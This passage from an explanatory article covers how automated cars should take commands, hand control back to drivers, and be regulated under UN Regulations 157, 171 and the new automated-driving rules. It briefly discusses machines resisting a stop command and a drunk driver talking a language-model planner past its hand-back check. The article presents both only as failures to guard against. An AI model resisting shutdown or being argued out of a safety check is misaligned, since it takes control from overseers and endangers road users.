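Letting a machine refuse some commands is compatible with requiring it to stop when told. If a machine refuses to act, the person can often get the same thing done another way, but if it resists a stop, they may have no other way to end what it is doing. Microsoft's draft requires both refusing and stopping. According to Woollacott, it forbids models from helping with chemical or nuclear weapons, so a model should refuse such a request and still accept being shut down.

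| Command | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| "Set off," with a pedestrian in front | Decline and give the reason |
| "Stop," while the car is driving normally | Stop at the first safe place |
| "Stop," on a level crossing | Clear the rails, then stop |
| "Stop braking," with a pedestrian in front | Depends on who is driving |

The last row is difficult because the command is both an interruption and a dangerous order. Suppose the car is braking for a pedestrian and the driver presses the accelerator. The car would have to release the brakes under a rule against resisting any override, but keep them on under a rule against endangering others. The Tesla crash in Katy showed that accepting every override can be fatal.

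It helps to define an order to stop by the state it leaves the car in. Ending a journey leaves the car stationary, but ending emergency braking leaves it moving towards a pedestrian. If the car is driving, "stop braking" is an order to drive at the pedestrian, and the car should refuse. If a person is driving, the car is intervening in their driving when it brakes, and whether it may continue depends on the principle for takeovers. The principle that the car should accept correction doesn't settle this case, because a designer who lets the car override drivers at all has already decided that it should resist some human actions.

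### Advice from a remote assistant

In a driverless car, the person who corrects the machine may be in an office hundreds of miles away. SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice from a remote person that helps a driverless car continue its trip when it meets a situation it can't manage. It works roughly like this:

1. The car meets something it can't resolve, such as cones that seem to close every lane, and slows down or stops.
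2. It sends the assistant camera images and perhaps a question, such as which lane is open.
3. The assistant answers, or suggests a path.
4. The car compares the answer with its own sensors and limits, and does the driving itself.

If the remote person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, SAE International calls this remote driving, and that person is a driver. The distinction matters partly because of delay. If the video takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the response takes another quarter to return, a car at 50 mph has moved about 11 metres. That delay is dangerous when the remote person is steering, but matters little when they are telling the car which lane is open and the car is waiting or can brake by itself.

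In 2024, Waymo described its version, called "fleet response". Its assistants can see the car's camera views, answer its questions and propose a path, but the car doesn't rely on their input alone and stays in control throughout. In February 2026, the company told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars. With roughly 43 cars per assistant, they can't watch every car continuously, so the car has to detect when it needs help. The figures don't show how often the cars request help or how often the assistants' answers are wrong.

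The car should test the assistant's advice as it would any other command. An assistant who misreads a dim image might tell the car that a school bus has finished letting children off. A car that treated this as an order would drive past the bus, while one that treated it as advice could still stop for a child it detected. But a car that always relied on its own sensors over the assistant would have stayed stuck behind the empty bag. Designers have to decide which of the car's conclusions the assistant may correct, and the answer might depend on how much harm an error could do. A car driving over a supposed bag at walking pace has more chance to detect a mistake than one passing a school bus at 30 mph.

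The car should be bound to obey an assistant's instruction to stop, but not an instruction to go. Designers could therefore let more people stop a car than start one, much as Briggs and Scheutz reserve some goals for an administrator. Any passenger could end the trip, and an assistant could halt the car from outside, but only certain people could send it on again. Signals from strangers are harder to handle, because a pedestrian who waves at a car to stop may have seen a child behind it or may want to trap the passengers.

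## Writing the principles into requirements for a car

A stop command is easy to test, but most principles need more work before they can be tested. "Return control only to a driver who is able to drive" doesn't define "able", so two manufacturers could both claim to follow it and build cars that hand back control to very different drivers.

### From a principle to a test

A requirement is a statement that a finished car either meets or fails. To get from a principle to a requirement, a designer has to settle six things:

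1. The situation in which the requirement applies.
2. The quantity that the car measures.
3. The threshold at which the car must act.
4. The action it must take.
5. The fallback, in case the action is impossible or a sensor fails.
6. The test, including the results that count as failure.

Choosing the threshold requires most of the moral judgement. Engineers could get a candidate threshold from GenEth's cases or a fuzzy reasoner, and RSS and rulebooks provide formulas for some parts of driving.

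Keeping the principle written beside the requirement helps engineers see when the requirement needs changing, for example when a car passes its test but still gives control to someone half asleep.

### A hand-back requirement in full

Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 110 km/h towards roadworks that appear on its map. All the thresholds here are illustrative.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
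| Situation | The car is driving itself on a motorway at up to 110 km/h and will reach a limit it knows about |
| Measured | Seat belt, hands on the wheel, direction of gaze, eye closure |
| Threshold | For 5 seconds in a row, the driver has the belt fastened, at least one hand on the wheel and no eye closure longer than 0.5 seconds, and looks at the road or mirrors for at least 4 of the 5 seconds |
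| Action | Issue a takeover request 2.3 km before the limit, keep driving until the driver meets the threshold, then release the steering gradually over 3 seconds |
| Fallback | If the driver hasn't met the threshold within 30 seconds, slow down at 2 m/s² and stop, on a shoulder if there is one |
| Test | Six staged hand-backs, each repeated with different drivers |

The 2.3 km allows for three periods. The driver has up to 30 seconds to respond, the car takes 3 seconds to release the steering, and the driver then has 40 seconds before the roadworks. The last period is 40 seconds because Merat and colleagues found that steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. At 30.6 metres per second, the car covers about 2,230 metres in those 73 seconds. If the driver never responds, the car travels 917 metres while waiting and 233 metres while braking, which leaves more than a kilometre to look for a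 better place to stop.

The gaze threshold allows the driver to look elsewhere for one second in five, because drivers should check the blind spot before taking over.

| What the driver does | Result the car must produce |
|---|---|
| Puts down a tablet, takes the wheel and watches the road | Returns control after the 5-second check |
| Sleeps with a hand resting on the wheel | Keeps control and stops |
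| Holds the wheel while reading a phone | Keeps control and stops |
| Stamps on the accelerator without looking up | Keeps control and repeats the request |
| Meets the threshold, then closes their eyes while the car is releasing the steering | Resumes steering and repeats the request |
| Sits ready to drive, but low sun blinds the camera | Keeps control and stops |

The fourth row needs care because, according to SAE International, Level 3 systems disengage immediately when the user asks. The car therefore has to distinguish a request from a reflex. If a driver looking at their lap presses a pedal, the car could ignore it. But it could immediately accept firm steering from a driver who is watching the road and may have seen something the car missed.

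How many times testers repeat each case depends on how sure they want to be. To have 95% confidence that the car wrongly returns control to sleeping drivers less than 1% of the time, they need 299 runs without a mistake. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. Doing that many runs is feasible in a simulator but slow on a track, and the result applies only to drivers and lighting like those in the test.

A car that never returned control would pass most of these cases, so the requirement also needs a limit on withholding control from drivers who are ready. For example, it could require that 95% of ready drivers regain control within 10 seconds of taking the wheel. In the sixth row, withholding control means that the car stops for a driver who could have driven on.

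The specification also misses a driver whose mind is elsewhere, and tightening its thresholds wouldn't help.

### Requirements for four other principles

The thresholds in the next table are also illustrative.

| | Be predictable | Accept direction | Show limits | Take control only when justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The car is about to change lanes by itself | The driver cancels a lane change before the car crosses the line | Fog shortens the car's view | A person is driving towards a stationary vehicle |
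| Measured | Time from the signal to the first sideways movement | Time from the command to the start of the return | Distance at which the car can detect a stationary vehicle | Time to collision, and the driver's steering and braking |
| Threshold | At least 3 seconds | At most 0.5 seconds | Shorter than the stopping distance | Under 1.5 seconds, with no steering or braking |
| Action | Signal, wait, then move | Return to the original lane | Slow down and show the driver why | Brake at 8 m/s² |
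| Fallback | If the gap closes, stay in lane and cancel the signal | If another vehicle has filled the space, finish the change and tell the driver | Issue a takeover request, then stop | If the driver steers round the vehicle, ease off the brakes |
| Test | Drivers correctly predict the car's next move in 95% of 200 trials | Cancel at random moments, with and without traffic alongside | Place a dummy vehicle in artificial fog of several densities | Compare a sleeping driver with one about to overtake, at the same speed and gap |

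The predictability test measures what drivers expect, because a three-second signal is useless if nobody notices it. Narayanan's reasoner would fail the last test because it receives no input about the driver.

A threshold can also work at one speed and fail at another. At 50 mph, a car covers about 34 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs 31 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it can just avoid the crash if the brakes respond almost instantly. At 70 mph, it covers 47 metres but needs 61, so it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 34 mph. The designer must either make the car intervene earlier at high speed, which means overriding more drivers who were about to act, or accept that the car will make some crashes less severe rather than prevent them.

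### UN Regulation 157: automated lane keeping

Most countries outside North America limit manufacturers' freedom to make these choices. UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them, and those countries recognise each other's approvals.

Regulation 157 is the most detailed official version of the hand-back principle. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature, and calls a takeover request a "transition demand". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the text that took effect in January 2021, sets these limits:

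| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| The driver leaves the seat | Takeover request after more than 1 second |
| The car checks whether the driver is available | At least two separate signs, such as blinking or a deliberate movement, within the last 30 seconds |
| The driver seems unavailable | Immediate warning, then a takeover request if the warning lasts 15 seconds |
| The driver doesn't respond to the request | Stronger alert within 4 seconds of the request |
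| The driver still doesn't respond | The car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request |
| The car carries out that manoeuvre | It aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |

Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving two signs of being available. If the car uses all the time it is allowed, it starts warning after 30 seconds, issues a request after 45 and can begin to stop after 55, by which time it has travelled about 2 km at 130 km/h. The delay is less alarming because the car is still driving, and the 10-second wait after the request gives a slow driver a chance to respond.

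If the car can foresee a limit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. UNECE says the car must also suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving. A film on the dashboard would therefore disappear when the request began, but one on a handheld phone would keep playing.

During a request, the car can return control when the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention, which it can judge from gaze or head movement. The manufacturer has to specify and document how the car confirms this. The five-second check in the worked example is stricter because it also sets a minimum duration.

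Regulation 157 also lets the driver direct the car. The driver's steering overrides the system once it exceeds a threshold, which is set to prevent accidental override and depends partly on whether the driver is attentive. But the car may suppress driver input that creates an imminent risk of collision. This is one way to handle a driver who orders the car to stop braking for a pedestrian.

The "01 series" of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023 according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, expanded the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a maximum speed of 130 km/h and automatic lane changes among the additions. In September 2026 Britain and Germany were still proposing changes to the regulation's rules on manufacturers' safety management.

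### UN Regulation 171: driver control assistance

Regulation 171, which applies to Level 2 systems, took effect on 22 September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation originally required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and required the car to monitor their gaze and raise an alarm after 5 seconds of inattention, according to *New UN regulation paves the way* by the European transport partnership ERTICO.

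At 110 km/h, a car covers 153 metres in those five seconds, and drivers in the Volvo track test had less time than that once the obstacle reappeared. A gaze alarm also wouldn't have helped the drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Regulation 171 uses "mode awareness" requirements to address drivers who watch the road but trust the car too much. Manufacturers must make sure that drivers know what the system can do and don't overestimate it. This captures the principle of showing limits, but it is much harder to test than a five-second alarm, because a manufacturer can more easily prove that it gave drivers the information than that they believed it.

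In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes that would let cars overtake and make other manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but not elsewhere. By April, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) was listing further proposals on how a car detects an inattentive driver and starts a manoeuvre.

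These changes weaken directability even if the driver can still cancel every manoeuvre. A driver who has to confirm an overtake must think about it first. If the driver can only cancel it, the car treats silence as consent, as in the off-switch game, and the driver may not notice the overtake until it has begun.

### The newer UN rules for automated driving systems

The newest UN rules cover automated driving from Level 3 upwards. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes two versions. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The other is a "global technical regulation", a template that countries such as the United States and China can put into their own law.

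On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the binding version, draft Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of the countries object.

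Regulation 157 mostly sets limits that a tester can check. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules depend more on how manufacturers manage safety, on monitoring after sale and on a "safety case". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. For the example hand-back requirement, the claim would be that the car returns control only to drivers who are able to drive. The argument would explain how the four measurements show this, and the evidence would include the 299 runs with sleeping drivers.

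The rules cover several of the principles for cooperation. In its comments on the draft template, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) lists clear communication of the system's status and capabilities, appropriate takeover requests, and prevention of misuse, and supports adopting all of them in US law. The car must also tell the user immediately whether an attempt to switch on a feature has worked, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. That would prevent the mistake of the Tesla driver who thought the autopilot was already on. But Sidley notes that the draft template sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

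The draft template requires the car to keep assessing whether the user is "awake" and "correctly seated" before it starts to hand back control. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supports the principle but objects that the draft doesn't define either term clearly. It takes "awake" to mean not sleeping, and "correctly seated" to mean not reclined or too far from the controls. A driver sitting upright and texting would pass under that reading. A correction to the wording of the draft UN regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the regulation also has a criterion about gaze towards the area relevant to driving, which could exclude the texting driver.

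Inside Global Tech gives disabling the manual controls while the system is driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse, but this might conflict with directability. It makes sense in a driverless taxi, where a passenger might grab the wheel. In a Level 3 car, the driver needs a way to regain control, so the safeguard has to distinguish a deliberate attempt to take over from an accidental touch.

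### Britain's safety principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The section headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024) says these must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

The Department for Transport published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). They require self-driving vehicles to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, stay under control, deal with hazards proactively, adapt to the conditions, behave predictably, and improve road safety for everyone. They also require the vehicles to interact safely with other road users and emergency services, operate only within their limits, and suit the territory where they drive. According to the BIBA (2026) summary for insurance brokers, the consultation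 closed on 9 September and the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

These are principles in the sense used here, because the minister must have "particular regard" to them and the draft doesn't rank them. If a car can avoid a child only by crossing a solid line, the first principle is a reason to stay in lane and the third is a reason to cross. Someone has to judge between them. The draft also sets no time limits.

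The draft deliberately omits the principle in the worked specification. *Automated vehicles* explains that the statement is about whether a vehicle can drive itself, so the safety of handing control back to a person belongs in other rules. It also leaves explainability to other rules. The predictability principle requires that other road users can understand the car's behaviour and signals, so a car could meet it fully and still confuse the person in the driving seat.

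| Principle | Regulation 157 | Regulation 171 | New UN rules | Britain's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return control only to an able driver | Yes, with time limits | Driver must stay engaged throughout | Yes, mostly without numbers | Left to other rules |
| Be predictable | Partly, through alerts in a set order | Partly, through mode awareness | Partly, through information about status | Yes, for other road users |
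| Accept direction | Yes, unless it risks a collision | Yes, but the driver may have to cancel rather than confirm | Partly | From emergency services and officials |
| Show limits | Through takeover requests | Through information for drivers | Yes | Car must recognise limits, with no duty to show the driver |
| Take control only when justified | No | Not from a driver who is engaged | No | No |

The last row is nearly empty because the UN rules and Britain's draft mostly cover systems that a person has chosen to switch on. Separate UN rules cover automatic emergency braking. None of the four texts specifies when a car may take over from the driver at 50 mph and keep driving.

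### A careful driver or a list of rules

Regulators can require a car to drive as well as a careful and competent person, or they can list what it must do. Regulation 157 is mostly a list of requirements. The new UN rules and Britain's draft rely on the comparison with a person, which also covers situations nobody has listed.

The main objection to the comparison is that nobody can measure it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, rarely want the same thing from regulators, but both told the US government that the comparison needs objective criteria. Until those exist, Consumer Reports wants independent experts to check manufacturers' claims, while the Alliance would rely on the "absence of unreasonable risk", which American law already uses but which is no easier to measure. The Alliance's legal argument for objective criteria is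 stronger, because US vehicle standards have to be objective enough for manufacturers to certify their own cars.

One way to make the standard measurable is to define a reference driver. Regulation 157 includes a model of an attentive driver for judging which cut-ins a car should be able to handle. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 to start braking, and 0.6 more to reach full braking of 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and another vehicle cuts in at a steady 40 km/h, the gap closes at 5.6 metres per second.

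1. Before braking begins, the model driver closes 6.4 metres of the gap.
2. While the brakes build up, they close another 2.9 metres.
3. Under full braking, they close 0.7 metres before the two speeds match.

The driver avoids a crash if the gap is more than about 10 metres when the risk becomes apparent, and the automated car should do at least as well. The calculation is easy to check, but it only accounts for quick braking. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, after seeing the other vehicle edge towards the line.

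The other way is to list behaviours. Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether to compare automated lane keeping with a driver good enough to train as an examiner. A British proposal for guidance on the UN rules, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would allow both reference drivers and behaviours. Another draft would have manufacturers explain their method, and it would not presume that any one approach is better. This flexibility lets manufacturers choose the comparison that suits them, so the result depends heavily on whoever reviews their choice.

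Some respondents to the British government wanted a numerical standard instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. *Automated vehicles* rejects this for now, because early fleets will be too small to produce significant results and because collision figures only become available after the cars are on the road.

A small trial would take years to show that automated cars crash less often than careful drivers. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles (an illustrative figure). An automated fleet would have to cover about 30 million miles without a serious crash before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A trial of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take six years. Crash rates become useful once fleets are large. The consultation cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7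 million miles without a driver.

A larger problem for cooperation is that careful drivers rarely share their controls or hand them over at speed, so their behaviour can't show how a car should do either. The closest human model is probably a driving instructor with dual controls, who lets the learner drive, brakes when necessary, explains why and gives control back. Regulators who want a human standard for takeovers could start by studying instructors. For hand-backs, detailed limits like those in Regulation 157 seem more useful than a comparison with ordinary drivers.

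### Consumer tests

Regulations set the minimum standard a car must meet to be sold, and consumer ratings give manufacturers a reason to exceed it. In 2020, Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, introduced a grading for assisted driving that directly scores the cooperation between driver and car.

The grading has three scores, each out of 100. Vehicle assistance measures how well the car steers and controls its speed. Driver engagement covers driver monitoring, how clearly the car shows its status, whether the marketing exaggerates what the car can do, and how well the car lets the driver steer along with it. Safety backup covers what happens in an emergency, including when the driver doesn't respond. The total is the safety backup score plus the lower of the other two.

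That last rule substantially lowered the Tesla Model 3's total. The car scored 87 for assistance and 95 for safety backup but only 36 for driver engagement, so its total was 36 + 95, or 131, and its grade was "Moderate". Averaging assistance and engagement would have given it about 157. Because only the lower of those two scores counts, a manufacturer can't make up for an inattentive driver with better steering. This suits Level 2, where the driver has to catch the car's mistakes.

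The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, rates only the safeguards. In March 2024 it tested 14 partly automated systems and rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable. It wants the car to monitor both gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, and keep lane-centring on when the driver adjusts the steering. It also wants the driver to start or confirm every automatic lane change, whereas the 2026 changes to Regulation 171 would let the car act without confirmation.

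Ratings like these reward features that should keep drivers engaged. They don't measure how drivers behave after six months, when they are used to the alerts. Testers could measure this by lending cars to ordinary drivers and staging a harmless failure at the end, much as Nkusi and colleagues did in a simulator, but this kind of test would be slower and more expensive.

### Principles in plain language

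Designers can also give the principle to a driving model in words. A model that accepts images and text can process "Return control only to a driver who is able to drive" together with images of the scene, write out its reasoning and propose an action. It may cope with cases that the specification doesn't cover. A driver with a badly bleeding hand could hold the wheel, watch the road and pass every check in the worked example, but a language model might recognise that the driver needs help.

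*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that retrieves the traffic rules and safety guidance relevant to the scene, then uses a language model to judge possible actions against them. The model treats legal rules as binding and the guidance as advice, a division much like the one between constraints and principles. Engineers can adapt the planner to another region by changing the documents it searches.

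Writing out reasons can also improve the driving. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a model that writes out the reasons for its next action before it plans a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that only planned paths. A model can write a sensible explanation and then do something else, but further training improved the agreement between this model's reasoning and its actions by 37%.

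The main difficulty in verifying a language model is that an engineer can only try many cases and look at the results. With the worked specification, the engineer can read the code and confirm that closed eyes block a hand-back whatever else is happening. Even 2,995 successful runs of the language model with sleeping drivers would show only that the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand, and the engineer might have to repeat them after rewording the principle or updating the model. The model's written reasons help the engineer find mistakes, but they don't prove what caused an action.

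Language also gives people a new way to get past the check. A drunk driver might insist, "I'm fine, give me the wheel," and a model that takes into account what people tell it could comply, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot did when a person promised to catch it.

A safer arrangement is to let the model add caution but not remove it. It could delay a hand-back, ask the driver a question or call for help, but the car would return control only if the numerical check also passed. Engineers could then verify the check as they would without the model. The disadvantage is that the model couldn't help the driver who is ready to drive while low sun blinds the camera, even if it could tell from the conversation that they were wide awake.
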